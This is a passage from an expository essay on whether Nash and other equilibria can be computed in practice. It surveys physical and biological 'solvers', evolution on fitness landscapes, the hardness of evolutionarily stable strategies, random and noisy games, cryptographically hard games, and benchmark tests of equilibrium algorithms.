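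This hardness affects whether anyone can refute the claim that players are at equilibrium. A set of preferences that fits the data is a short proof that the claim is consistent with them, but there may be no short proof that the claim is inconsistent with them. Gradwohl and Shmaya (2015) propose that a theory should count as falsifiable only if, whenever an observation contradicts it, there is a short proof of the contradiction. On data like those of Galambos, the claim that players with unknown payoffs are at a Nash equilibrium fails this standard unless NP equals co-NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

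### From explaining to forecasting

The results on shoppers and low-rank games answer one objection, that an equilibrium can't explain observed behavior because nobody could have computed it. There is often a game with an easily computed equilibrium that explains the same behavior. However, an economist picks that game after seeing the data, and it may be useless for predicting what happens next.

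If prices fall and hundreds of new baskets become affordable, the simple shopper still buys one from the old list and leaves the rest of the money unspent. A real person with the same past purchases probably wouldn't. Echenique, Golovin and Wierman write in *Complexity and economics* (2011) that the utility function they construct is easy to maximize for every budget. It therefore always gives a forecast with little computation, but past purchases can't show that the forecast is right.

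The same thing happens in the Heads-and-Tails game if Row's prize for matching on Heads rises from 2 to 9. In the true game, only Column's mix changes. In the substitute game, where Row used to get 2/3 in every cell, adding the same 7 points to that prize makes Heads strictly better for Row unless Column never plays Heads. In equilibrium, then, either Row always plays Heads or Column always plays Tails. The two games fit the original observation equally well but predict different behavior after the prize changes. Barman and colleagues say that they are testing whether equilibrium can explain the data, and they do not claim to recover the actual payoffs.

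Some preferences wouldn't show up in play however long the economist watched. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, give the example of a game with two equilibria, one of which both players prefer. A player's choices reveal which action they prefer given what the other does, but not which equilibrium they prefer, because no player can choose the other's action. Similarly, the choices of the friends who go out to eat can show that each would rather eat together than alone, but not which restaurant either would pick for both. A forecaster would need to know that if one friend could book a table for two.

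The revealed-preference reply doesn't apply when the payoffs are known in advance. The rules of poker fix what each hand pays in chips, and an experimenter who pays volunteers by a set schedule knows how much money each outcome brings. If the players care only about those winnings, nobody can replace a hard game with an easier one that fits the same choices. An equilibrium prediction must then be about the game they are playing, and they may be unable to reach an equilibrium of it.

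## Can physical or biological systems solve problems that computers cannot?

The claim that players may be unable to reach an equilibrium rests on Roughgarden's point that a computer could imitate them. It would fail if people, or crowds, or matter in general could do quickly what a computer can't imitate in any feasible time. Computer scientists usually assume that nothing in nature can do this, and they call the assumption the extended Church–Turing thesis. It holds that an ordinary computer with a supply of random numbers can simulate any physical process with at most a polynomial slowdown. (The original Church–Turing thesis concerns what computers can calculate eventually, however long it takes.)

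The extended thesis is a claim about physics, so nobody can prove it as a theorem, and it would be false under some other laws of physics. For example, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) shows that a computer able to send information back in time could quickly solve NP-complete problems. In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson (2005) argues that physicists could treat the hardness of these problems as a constraint on new theories, and that their hardness might one day have the status of the second law of thermodynamics. He also surveys the natural processes that people have proposed as exceptions.

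### Many searchers at once

Markets and ecosystems have an enormous number of parts working at once. If a search takes 2ⁿ steps, each doubling of the number of searchers raises the largest feasible *n* by one. Ten billion is about 2³³, so ten billion agents who share the work perfectly can raise the largest feasible *n* by about 33.

| Searchers | Increase in feasible *n* |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 |
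| 10 billion | 33 |
| 10²⁰ | 66 |
| 10³⁰ (roughly the number of bacteria on Earth) | 100 |

If one agent can manage *n* = 50, ten billion can manage 83. The increase is larger if the number of steps grows more slowly (about 330 for 2ⁿᐟ¹⁰ steps, for example), but in both cases it stays fixed however large the problem is. Aaronson calls even 10²⁰ processors "peanuts" for logic problems with hundreds of thousands of variables.

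Time helps in the same way. If 10³⁰ bacteria had divided every hour for four billion years, and each division had produced a new DNA sequence, there would have been about 2¹⁴⁵ sequences, enough to cover every sequence of 72 letters. A typical bacterial gene has about 1,000 letters, so evolution can't have found such genes by trying every sequence and must have built on partial successes.

### Quantum computers

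Quantum computers are the one serious reason to revise the thesis. Peter Shor showed that they could factor whole numbers in polynomial time, and nobody knows how to do this on an ordinary computer. If factoring is hard for ordinary computers, and engineers can build large quantum ones, then the thesis is false as stated. The natural repair is to replace "ordinary computer" with "quantum computer" in the thesis, and to make the same change to the laptop in Jain's slogan.

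Describing the state of an *n*-bit quantum computer takes 2ⁿ numbers, called amplitudes, but measuring the machine gives only one candidate solution, with a probability that depends on its amplitude. Popular articles overlook this limit when they say that the machine tries all 2ⁿ solutions at once. A useful algorithm has to concentrate the amplitude on correct answers. Aaronson reports a 1994 proof that a quantum computer needs about √*N* look-ups to find one marked item among *N* unsorted ones, which means about 2ⁿᐟ² steps for 2ⁿ candidates. If its steps were as fast as an ordinary computer's, a quantum computer could handle *n* = 100 in the time the ordinary one takes for *n* = 50. That is a larger gain than ten billion helpers would give, but the time still grows exponentially.

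The proof covers only methods that test candidates without using the problem's structure. A cleverer quantum algorithm for NP-complete problems remains possible, but nobody has found one and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

This pessimism doesn't automatically extend to Nash equilibria, because finding one is probably not NP-hard. Factoring is probably not NP-hard either, and quantum computers can do it quickly. *On the black-box complexity of Sperner's Lemma* (Friedl, Ivanyos and colleagues) studies a problem in PPAD whose input is a large triangle divided into small ones, with one of three colors at each corner. A rule about the colors on the boundary guarantees that some small triangle has all three, and the task is to find one. If an algorithm can only look up colors one at a time, and there are *n* corners, an ordinary computer needs about √*n* look-ups and a quantum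 computer needs at least about *n*¹ᐟ⁸. When a short program describes the coloring, both *n* and *n*¹ᐟ⁸ can be exponential in the program's length, so a fast quantum algorithm would have to exploit the program itself instead of only looking up colors.

Cryptography gives another reason to doubt that quantum computers can find equilibria quickly. A fast way to find equilibria would also solve the Short Integer Solution problem, and cryptographers are using close relatives of that problem to replace codes that quantum computers could break. Letting the players use quantum states as strategies would not help either. *BQP and PPAD* (2011) proves that a quantum computer can quickly find the resulting equilibria only if it can quickly solve every problem in PPAD.

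### Soap films

The shortest road network joining several towns, with extra junctions wherever they help, is called a Steiner tree, and finding one is NP-hard. According to computer science folklore, a soap film can find one in seconds. If someone puts pegs between two glass plates and dips them in soapy water, the film that remains forms a network joining the pegs.

In 2004 Bringsjord and Taylor used this to argue that P = NP. They reasoned that soap films solve the problem in polynomial time and obey classical physics, and that computers can simulate classical physics with a polynomial slowdown. They concluded that a computer could solve the problem quickly too. The laptop argument uses the same thesis in the opposite direction, to infer what nature can't do from what computers can't do.

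The weak point is the claim that the film finds the shortest network. A film shrinks until no small movement would shorten it further, which may happen at a longer network. For four pegs at the corners of a 4-by-3-inch rectangle, the shortest network has two junctions joined by a segment parallel to the long sides, and is 9.2 inches long. Another network has its middle segment parallel to the short sides and is 9.9 inches long. Any small change to this second network makes it longer, so a film that forms in that shape will stay in it.

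Aaronson tried it on problems with three to seven pegs, using two glass plates, copper rods and a tub of soapy water. With three or four pegs the film usually formed the shortest network, but it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs twice could give different networks, and some didn't connect all the pegs. Some films started in a poor arrangement and took around ten seconds to relax into a better one, even with four or five pegs. This was one person's informal trial, and he reported no success rates, but the rectangle shows that the film can get stuck even in a perfect experiment.

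### Magnets and proteins

A spin glass is a magnetic material whose atoms act like tiny magnets, each pointing up or down. Some pairs have lower energy when they point the same way, and others when they point opposite ways. Often no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. For example, if every pair among three atoms has lower energy when the two point opposite ways, at least one pair must point the same way. As the material cools, it tends to settle in an arrangement whose energy no single flip would lower, but which may have far more energy than the best arrangement.

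Even reaching such an arrangement can take too long. Minimizing the energy is equivalent to a problem called Max-Cut. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) reviews what mathematicians know about solving it one improving flip at a time. If no atom interacts with more than three others, every sequence of improving flips is short. If atoms can interact with four others, some materials have starting arrangements from which every such sequence is exponentially long.

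A protein is a chain that folds into a particular shape, often in less than a second, although finding the lowest-energy shape is NP-hard in standard simplified models. Aaronson suggests that evolution selected proteins that fold reliably. An organism that depended on a protein with unpredictable folding would be at a disadvantage, so the proteins found in living things are probably unusually easy cases. Even these sometimes misfold, as prions do. We would have no reason to expect a protein designed to encode a hard logic problem to fold as quickly.

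### Climbing a fitness landscape

Evolution isn't obviously limited to easy cases, because nobody chose the cases it faces for being easy. Biologists often picture it as a climb on a fitness landscape. Every possible genotype has a fitness, and two genotypes are neighbors if a single mutation separates them. Selection moves a population to fitter and fitter neighbors until it reaches a local peak, where no single mutation helps. If each gene were a player that chose its own variant, and all received the organism's fitness as their payoff, a local peak would be a Nash equilibrium.

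Sewall Wright, who introduced fitness landscapes in 1932, wrote that selection "will easily carry the species to the nearest peak". Biologists have long known that the nearest peak may be low. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, asked whether populations can reach even that peak in a reasonable time.

Suppose there are three genes with two variants each, and fitness rises in this order:

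000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100

Each genotype is one mutation from the next, so a population can climb through all eight. It can also go straight from 000 to the peak at 100 if the right mutation comes first. The pattern extends to any number of genes, and with 30 genes the longest climb passes through about a billion genotypes.

On other landscapes, even the shortest uphill path to a fitness peak is very long. Kaznatcheev used a standard model in which each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own variant and those of *K* other genes. If *K* is 0, a population needs at most one mutation per gene to reach a peak. But when *K* is 2, some landscapes with *n* genes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant *c* above zero. This result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture in complexity theory.

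A population might avoid these paths through sex or several mutations at once. But finding a local peak is among the hardest problems in PLS, the class of searches for a local optimum. If PLS contains any intractable problem, no process that a computer can simulate quickly will reach a peak efficiently on every one of these landscapes. This includes processes biologists haven't discovered.

Even when a short path exists, a population may not take it. Kaznatcheev describes landscapes with a single peak that is never more than *n* mutations away, but a population that takes uphill mutations at random will almost certainly need a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in *n* to reach it. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) reports similar delays for populations searching for sequences that encode a new function. On many landscapes,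 the search time is exponential in the length of the sequence, even when selection pushes broadly in the right direction.

The length of a climb depends heavily on how the genes interact. If connecting every two interacting genes with a line produces a tree, every climb takes at most *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 genes. Kaznatcheev and Volgering constructed an only slightly more complicated landscape, in which groups of eight genes form a chain, and proved that every climb by natural selection, one mutation at a time, is exponentially long from a certain starting point. Yet a computer can quickly find this landscape's highest peak by working along the chain, keeping track of at most four genes at a time.

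All these landscapes are mathematical constructions, and biologists know little about real ones. The most extensive study that Kaznatcheev cites measured 418 of the 512 combinations of nine mutations. Some real landscapes are clearly easy. Immune cells adapt their antibodies to a new infection within days, usually after only six to eight DNA changes. But an enzyme raises the mutation rate of the antibody genes about a millionfold, and Kaznatcheev suspects evolution has shaped their landscape to make good antibodies easy to find.

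### Bacteria that keep improving

The longest test of whether a population reaches a fitness peak began in 1988, when Richard Lenski started 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one strain. Each day the researchers move 1% of each culture to fresh medium with the same small amount of sugar, so the bacteria go through about 6.6 generations a day in a nearly constant environment.

Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, tested nine of the populations at 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000 generations, in more than 1,100 competitions against a common rival. Average fitness rose in all nine populations over both intervals, by about 5.1% in total. A curve with a ceiling, fitted to earlier data, had predicted a rise of 1.3%, and a power law, in which gains slow but never stop, 3.9%.

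These populations were evidently not at a peak after 60,000 generations, but that doesn't mean the peak is exponentially far away. According to the University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution*, Kaznatcheev argued in the journal *Genetics* in 2019 that hard landscapes can produce this slow power-law decline. Lenski and colleagues describe a model that produces a power law without assuming a hard landscape. In it, lineages with different useful mutations compete, and each mutation helps less in bacteria that are already fitter.

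An easy landscape could also take a long time to climb. Kaznatcheev cites an estimate by Lenski that as few as 100 beneficial point mutations spread through a population in its first 20,000 generations. At that rate, a population with 1,000 independent improvements available would need 200,000 generations, or more than 80 years in the laboratory, to acquire them all. The experiment is good evidence against assuming that a population is already at equilibrium, but we can't yet tell from it whether the landscape is hard or is easy and just takes a long time to climb.

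### Strategies that resist invasion

In a fitness landscape, an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what others do. When fitness does depend on others, biologists often look for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS), a strategy that a small group of mutants can't invade once the whole population plays it. An ESS must be a best response to itself. If a mutant strategy does equally well against the ESS, the ESS must do strictly better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself.

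*The Exact Computational Complexity of Evolutionarily Stable Strategies* (Conitzer, 2018) illustrates this with the Hawk–Dove game. Two Doves get 1 each, two Hawks get −1 each, and when a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 2 and the Dove gets 0. If everyone plays each strategy half the time, any mutant averages 1/2 against the population, the same as the residents. But a mutant that always plays Hawk gets −1 against its own kind, while the residents average −1/2 against it, so the mutants die out. Rock-paper-scissors has no ESS, because at its only equilibrium a mutant that always plays Rock does exactly as well as everyone else.

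In 2008 Etessami and Lochbihler published a proof that deciding whether a game has an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is both NP-hard and co-NP-hard, the latter meaning at least as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short proofs. Conitzer then showed that it is among the hardest problems in the class Σ₂ᴾ, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP. The question has two layers because it asks whether some strategy resists every possible invader.

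In Conitzer's construction, mutants of a single type do badly against one another. But a group of *k* different types can do exactly as well as the residents if each does well against all the others, and this is enough to make the residents' strategy unstable. Deciding whether such a group exists amounts to deciding whether a network contains *k* points that are all linked to each other, which is an NP-complete problem. A population might therefore repel every mutant type separately and still be vulnerable to some combination of them.

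Conitzer notes the irony that biologists often use the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) to model how a simple process reaches equilibrium, although an ESS appears to be much harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. But the hardness theorem is about deciding whether a game has an ESS, which evolution never has to do. *Computing Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) also points out that the theorem doesn't cover finding an ESS in games known to have one.

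The hardness results still suggest that evolution probably can't reach an ESS in a feasible time in every game that has one. If some process could, a researcher could find out whether a game has an ESS by simulating the process and looking at where it ended. If that state were not an ESS, an invader that defeated it would be a short proof that the game had none. Every "no" would then have a short proof, and because the question is NP-hard, NP would equal co-NP, which is considered unlikely. Conitzer adds that the games that arise in biology may have enough structure to be easy.

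### What fast settling is evidence of

None of these systems is good evidence that nature quickly solves hard problems in general. Soap films and spin glasses can settle at local optima, and proteins and antibodies probably face problems that selection has made easy. If prices in a market stop moving within minutes, the extended thesis suggests that either the prices are not an equilibrium or this market's equilibrium was not hard to find. An economist who knows what the traders want can find out which by checking whether supply equals demand at those prices, as experimenters do in laboratory markets.

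Even if the market passes, its success is evidence only about markets like it. Established markets may also have been through selection, as natural proteins have, since traders have reason to leave a market whose prices never settle. A newly designed market hasn't been through that selection, so the record of older markets may make its equilibrium look easier to reach than it is.

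## Are hard games rare?

A newly designed market may have an equilibrium that is hard to reach, but the PPAD theorems don't show how likely that is. Their proofs use strange games whose payoffs force the players to do arithmetic. Kalai's *Technical Perspective* reports the objection that games constructed to make an algorithm fail seldom arise in practice. The Harvard economist Ben Golub argues similarly in Pacific Standard's *Could Economics Benefit From Computer Science Thinking?* that hardness results that seem sweeping may concern only the worst case, and that real markets may be set up, on purpose or by accident, in ways that make their problems easier.

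The simplex algorithm is a good precedent for this objection. George Dantzig developed it in 1947 to solve linear programs. It takes exponential time on some specially constructed inputs, but it works so well on ordinary ones that companies have relied on it for decades. If equilibria are likewise easy to compute in ordinary games, we can learn little about markets from the worst case.

Whether hard games are rare depends on how the games are chosen, and computer scientists have tried several ways of choosing them.

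### Games with random payoffs

A problem is hard on average if every fast algorithm fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from a stated distribution. The simplest way to generate a random two-player game is to fill both payoff tables with independent random numbers, for example from a bell curve.

Many of these games have an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. A cell of the table is such an equilibrium if Row's payoff is the highest in its column and Column's payoff is the highest in its row. With *n* actions per player, each condition holds with probability 1/*n*, so both hold with probability 1/*n*². The table has *n*² cells, so a game has one such equilibrium on average. In large games, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

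Equilibria in which each player mixes two actions are even more common. For any two of Column's actions, an average of *h* pairs of rows can tie for best against some mix of the two, where *h* grows slowly with *n*. The same kind of counting gives an average of *h*² such equilibria per game. Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) used small equilibria like these to build a fast algorithm for random games. Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) report in *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game* that the chance that a game has no equilibrium with two actions each is at most proportional to 1/log *n*.

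A computer can therefore solve most random games by trying only the small supports. With 50 actions per player, each player has 1,225 possible two-action supports, which gives about 1.5 million pairs to test. A full search would have to test about 10³⁰ pairs.

The few remaining games can still make the average running time very long. When the search through small supports finds no equilibrium, the algorithm falls back on a general method such as Lemke–Howson. The best known bound on that method's running time grows like 2.6ⁿ for n actions, which is about 5 × 10²⁰ steps for 50 actions. Even if only one game in a million needed that many, the average would be about 5 × 10¹⁴ steps.

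For 20 years nobody could prove that any algorithm has a polynomial average running time on random games. Collevecchio and colleagues have now proved it for most random win-lose games, in which every payoff is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise. If *p* is large, some cell almost certainly gives both players 1, which is an equilibrium because neither can do better. With 50 actions each and *p* = 1/2, the chance that no such cell exists is about 10⁻³¹². If *p* is tiny, some rows and columns contain no wins, which produces another kind of equilibrium in which each player uses a single action. For intermediate *p*, the algorithm searches for actions whose wins form a closed loop. The proof covers every *p* except for narrow ranges near 1/*n* and 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of actions each player has.

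Finding an equilibrium of a win-lose game is PPAD-complete in the worst case, but a win-lose game with payoffs chosen by coin tosses is almost never hard to solve. The objection that hard games are rare is therefore largely right for random games.

### What random payoffs leave out

However, economists rarely study games with random payoffs. Roughgarden points out that many well-studied classes of games have a structure that occurs with probability zero under the most popular definitions of a random game. Suppose two shops each choose a price in whole cents. A shop that charges $10.01 will usually earn almost the same as it would at $10.00. In a random game, the payoffs from those two prices would be unrelated.

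Even a simple relation between the players' payoffs can make equilibria that use few actions much rarer. If each player has ten actions and all payoffs are drawn independently, about two games in three have an equilibrium in single actions. If the game is zero-sum, so that Column's payoffs are the negatives of Row's, only about one in 9,000 does. *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria* (Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues, 2020) explains that a combination of actions that is exceptionally good for one player is then likely to be exceptionally bad for the other. The equilibria of random zero-sum games tend to spread over many actions, so searching only small supports would usually fail. Linear programming still solves these games, but it wouldn't if the payoffs were only partly opposed.

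Roughgarden prefers to work out which structure an application imposes and then prove that games with that structure are easy or hard. Few structures are known to make two-player games easy. Zero-sum games are easy, and in these the two players' payoff tables add up to a table of zeros. Collevecchio and colleagues note that there is also a polynomial-time algorithm when the summed table has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of a single row. At rank three, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete again. It is also PPAD-complete for games with only a few nonzero payoffs in each row and column.

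Congestion games are a more natural class. Each player picks a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and each resource causes a delay that depends on how many others use it. Every congestion game has an equilibrium in single actions, because whenever a driver switches to a faster route, a certain total over all the roads falls by exactly the time the driver saves. The total can't fall forever, so the switching must stop at an equilibrium. But Roughgarden shows that finding such an equilibrium is PLS-hard in general, and that the drivers may need an enormous number of switches to get there. So hard games also occur in a class that wasn't designed to be hard. This is again a worst-case result, though, and the hard networks may look nothing like real road networks.

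### Adding noise to the payoffs

Real payoffs are never exact, so economists shouldn't worry about a game that is hard only when every payoff has precisely the right value. Smoothed analysis tests whether games stay hard when their payoffs change slightly. An adversary chooses the worst possible game, and then small random noise changes every payoff. If the typical noisy version is easy whatever game the adversary chose, hardness depends on exact payoffs.

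Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng used this method in 2004 to explain why the simplex algorithm works well. They proved that the algorithm, with one standard rule for choosing its steps, is fast on noisy versions of every linear program. Computer scientists hoped for the same result for the Lemke–Howson algorithm. According to *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, this was the question people asked most often at talks on smoothed analysis.

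In that paper Chen, Deng and Teng proved that the hope was false for very small noise, unless every problem in PPAD has a fast randomized algorithm. If the noise moves each payoff by at most *σ*, then no player can gain more than 2*σ* in the original game by deviating from an equilibrium of the noisy game, because the payoffs from deviating and from staying have each moved by at most *σ*. A fast algorithm for noisy games would therefore find ε-Nash equilibria of the original game, with ε = 2*σ*. Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding such equilibria is PPAD-complete if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and ε shrinks like any fixed power of 1/*n*.

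The argument breaks down if the noise stays the same size as the game grows, say 1% of the range of payoffs. It would then require ε-Nash equilibria to be hard to find for a fixed ε, but an algorithm finds them in about *n* to the power (log *n*)/ε² steps, which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Chen, Deng and Teng conjectured that noise of a fixed size would make two-player games easy to solve.

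Boodaghians and colleagues disproved the conjecture, again assuming that some problems in PPAD have no fast randomized algorithm. For some fixed noise level above zero, finding an exact equilibrium of the noisy game is still PPAD-hard, however the noise is distributed within that level.

The proof by Boodaghians and colleagues starts with a small hard game and replaces each action with a large block of noisy copies. If a player spreads their choices evenly over 10,000 copies, the noise mostly cancels, and its typical size falls by a factor of 100. The payoffs of the hard game are the same in every copy, so they don't cancel. But the players might concentrate on a few copies whose payoffs the noise happened to raise, as they can in a random game. To prevent this, the proof adds a large random zero-sum game, because its equilibria spread over many actions. Every equilibrium of the combined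 game is then spread widely enough that an approximate equilibrium of the small hard game can be recovered from it, with an error too small for even the approximation algorithm to reach quickly.

This is consistent with the faster approximation algorithm, because the proof still works when the hard game's payoffs are much smaller than the noise. Players who ignore the hard game then lose very little, so their strategies can form an ε-Nash equilibrium that contains no information about that game. An exact equilibrium must take even these tiny payoffs into account. Whether they matter depends on whether approximate play is good enough for a prediction.

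Every hard game has some easy games close to it. For example, someone who already knows the equilibrium could write it into the digits of a tiny number and add that number to all of Row's payoffs. The players' incentives would stay the same, but anyone could read the equilibrium from the payoff table. Random noise would almost never encode the equilibrium this way.

The result is strong evidence that hard games are not limited to isolated, perfectly tuned payoffs. However, the games in the proof are enormous, because the proof turns a hard game with *b* actions into a noisy one with *b*¹⁰⁰ actions. Ten actions become 10¹⁰⁰. This growth is polynomial, and a more careful proof might need far fewer actions, but no market contains a game of that size. The proof also assumes that the noise in each cell is independent, whereas an error in a shop's estimate of demand would shift many of its payoffs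 together.

### Drawing hard games on purpose

Cryptographers need problems that are hard in typical cases, because a code that is hard to break only in the worst case can leave most messages readable. They have used such problems to construct games that a computer can generate quickly. If their assumptions hold, no fast algorithm can solve most of these games.

The construction starts with a long computation that has no known shortcut. For example, the computation can start with 2 and repeatedly square the result, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by some number *N*. If *N* is 253, this gives 2, 4, 16, 3, 9, 81, 236. If *N* is the product of two large secret primes, nobody knows how to find a very distant term much faster than by doing all the squarings.

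The next step is to turn the computation into a line. Each node has a step number and a value, and the successor circuit does one more squaring. Finding an end is not yet hard, because if the computation stops at step 6, a solver can make up a value for step 5 and reach the end of a wrong line by squaring it once. Every node must therefore also include a short proof that its value is correct, and the circuits disconnect any node whose proof fails. The proof must be easy to update from one step to the next. Finding a valid proof of a wrong value, or a second proof of a right one, must be infeasible, because either could create another line with an end that is easy to find.

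PPAD also requires a circuit that goes backward, but undoing a squaring is as hard as factoring *N*. A method that Charles Bennett published in 1989 for reversible computing avoids this problem by letting each node store several earlier values. To reach step 2, for example, the line stores the first value, stores the second, then erases the first. Each move is easy to undo because the first value can be recomputed from the start. Repeating the pattern reaches step 4 in nine moves and step 2ᵏ in 3ᵏ moves. No node stores more than *k* + 1 values, so a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs at most 101 values per node.

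The line now has a known start, and the only end a solver could hope to find is the last step of the computation. Payoffs that force players to do arithmetic then turn the line into a game, as in the PPAD-completeness proofs. The payoff table stays manageable because it encodes the two small circuits, not the whole line. Anyone who found an equilibrium quickly could read the final value from it without doing the squarings.

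### Weaker and weaker assumptions

The hardest part of this construction is the proof that each node carries. In 2015 Nir Bitansky, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen used a program that contains a secret key and signs each step. Given a step with a valid signature, the program returns the next step and a new signature. Anyone who extracted the key could sign the last step at once, so the construction relies on the assumption that obfuscation can hide it. *How hard are verifiable delay functions?* (Sur, 2022) describes the intermediate problem that Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen introduced, Sink of Verifiable Line, which they reduced to End of the Line.

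In 2019 Arka Rai Choudhuri and co-authors avoided obfuscation by using the Fiat–Shamir transformation. It takes a proof in which a checker asks random questions that the prover can't predict, and replaces each question with a hash, a scrambled summary of everything written so far. The result is a text that anyone can check later. The long computation in their construction counts the ways to satisfy a list of logical conditions. Their games are hard if this counting is hard and the hash function behaves like a source of random numbers. Sur notes that they reduced the counting to a relaxed version of Sink of Verifiable Line.

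No actual hash function is random, so researchers then looked for specific ones that they could prove good enough under standard assumptions. The bibliography of Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026), in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, shows how the assumptions changed:

| Year | What the hardness of the games rests on |
|---|---|
| 2015 | Indistinguishability obfuscation |
| 2019 | Counting solutions, with an idealized hash function |
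| 2021 | Learning with errors, even against sub-exponential algorithms |
| 2022 | Learning with errors and repeated squaring |
| 2023 | The decisional Diffie–Hellman problem |
| 2025 | Learning with errors |

Learning with errors is the problem of recovering unknown whole numbers from many linear equations in modular arithmetic, each of which is slightly wrong. Like the Short Integer Solution problem, it concerns lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). The Diffie–Hellman problem comes from the study of discrete logarithms. Given *g*, *g* to the power *a*, and *g* to the power *b*, where *a* and *b* are secret, the task is to tell *g* to the power *ab* from a random power of *g*. Large quantum computers could solve the Diffie–Hellman problem, but no one knows how they could solve learning with errors.

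Choudhuri's 2026 result needs a slightly weaker assumption, that the Short Integer Solution problem is hard, because a fast algorithm for that problem would also break learning with errors. Nobody has yet proved such a result from the minimal assumption of most cryptography, that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Fleming and colleagues note that this assumption isn't known to make PPAD hard even in the worst case.

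### A hard problem without a long computation

Fleming and colleagues found hard problems in PPAD in a different way, using the random oracle model. In this model, everyone can look up entries in a shared table of random numbers that is too large to read in full. They prove that a computer can quickly generate PPAD problems that any algorithm limited to polynomially many look-ups has a negligible chance of solving. Within the model, the proof needs no unproved assumption.

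Their problem has a huge number of points, arranged in overlapping groups. Each point has a random label or is blank, and the task is to find a group in which no label occurs exactly once. One group is all blank and doesn't count. Because of how the groups overlap, a solver who has looked up a feasible number of labels has seen much of only a few groups. Each of the others still has only a tiny chance of being a solution.

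A counting argument shows that a solution must exist. For each label, take 1 minus the number of points in a group that have it, then multiply the results to get the group's score. The score is zero if any label occurs exactly once. Each group also has a plus or minus sign, chosen so that the signed scores add up to zero however the points are labeled. The blank group contributes 1, so the other groups must contribute −1 in total, and at least one of them must have a nonzero score. The terms in the sum cancel in pairs, and following the pairs gives an instance of End of the Line.

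Earlier proofs of average-case hardness built problems in which evidence of a second line also counts as a solution. Fleming and colleagues show that such problems can be solved with polynomially many look-ups in the random oracle model, not counting the computation between look-ups. A random table alone therefore can't make them hard. ChatGPT 6 found the proof after they supplied two related results, and they then simplified it.

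Hardness in this model doesn't guarantee hardness in practice, because a real hash function is a short program that a solver could study instead of only looking up its outputs. Fleming and colleagues leave open whether a standard cryptographic assumption can replace the random table in their theorem.

### Do economic games resemble the hard ones?

If any of these cryptographic assumptions is right, a laptop could generate new hard games on demand. But every distribution of games that researchers have shown to be hard on average was built to be hard, with payoffs that encode something like a chain of squarings or a hash function. No theorem shows that the games economists study resemble these games more closely than they resemble games with random payoffs.

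Nobody has a distribution of the games that people play in the economy, so we can't say that hard games are rare. Golub's suggestion that markets are set up to be easy is plausible where the designer wants participants to find the equilibrium, as an auctioneer usually does. But a firm that designs a market might prefer rules that make the game hard if it profits when its rivals can't work out their best strategy, and the cryptographic results suggest that such rules exist.

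The objection therefore defeats the claim that equilibrium is too hard to compute in most games, because the hardness theorems never supported that claim. But it doesn't show that equilibrium is easy to compute in any particular game. To show that, an economist needs to identify a structure that makes the game easy, or run an algorithm on the game and see how long it takes.

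## How well do algorithms find equilibria in practice?

Kalai's *Technical Perspective* mentions an old way around worst-case theorems, which is to look for algorithms that work well on the games people want to solve, as the simplex algorithm does for linear programs. Testing such algorithms requires a good set of games. Until the early 2000s, researchers mostly used games with independent random payoffs. In 2004, *Run the GAMUT*, by Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues, introduced a program that generates many kinds of games from the research literature, including price competition, wars of attrition and choices of location. They found that the same algorithm's performance varied surprisingly widely across different kinds of games.

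### Small supports first

The most influential early test on these games, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham's *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium* (2005), used a very simple algorithm. It tries pairs of supports one at a time, starting with single actions and moving to larger ones, and favors pairs in which both players use the same number of actions.

With 300 actions per player, there are about 2 billion pairs of two-action supports, so the search also needs a way to skip most of them. After choosing two rows for Row, it discards any column that gives Column a lower payoff than some other column does against both rows. If the payoffs are independent and random, only about six of the 300 columns remain on average, which leaves fewer than a million pairs to test.

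Porter and colleagues compared this small-support search with the Lemke–Howson algorithm on 24 types of two-player game. They generated 100 games of each type, with 300 actions per player, and stopped each run after 30 minutes. The small-support search had the lower median time on every type. It solved at least as many games as Lemke–Howson on every type but one, where it solved six fewer. On random games with up to 1,000 actions per player, it solved every game, while Lemke–Howson solved none with more than 600.

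Porter and colleagues also tested the new search on games with six players and three to eight actions per player. It solved most of the games with seven or eight actions, while the two leading older methods solved none of them.

Porter and colleagues attributed these results as much to the structure of the games as to the quality of their technique. They explained that the games researchers had focused on tend to have at least one simple equilibrium. Many have an equilibrium in which each player chooses a single action, and the search checks for those first.

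The small-support search did badly when the players' interests were mostly opposed. In one family of games, the correlation between the two players' payoffs in each cell can be set anywhere from 1, where the players want the same thing, to −1, where the game is zero-sum. The search became much slower as the correlation fell from 0 to −0.3, and at −0.9 neither algorithm solved a single game. Games like these have fewer equilibria, and the equilibria tend to use about half of each player's actions. With 300 actions, each player has about 10⁸⁹ supports of that size.

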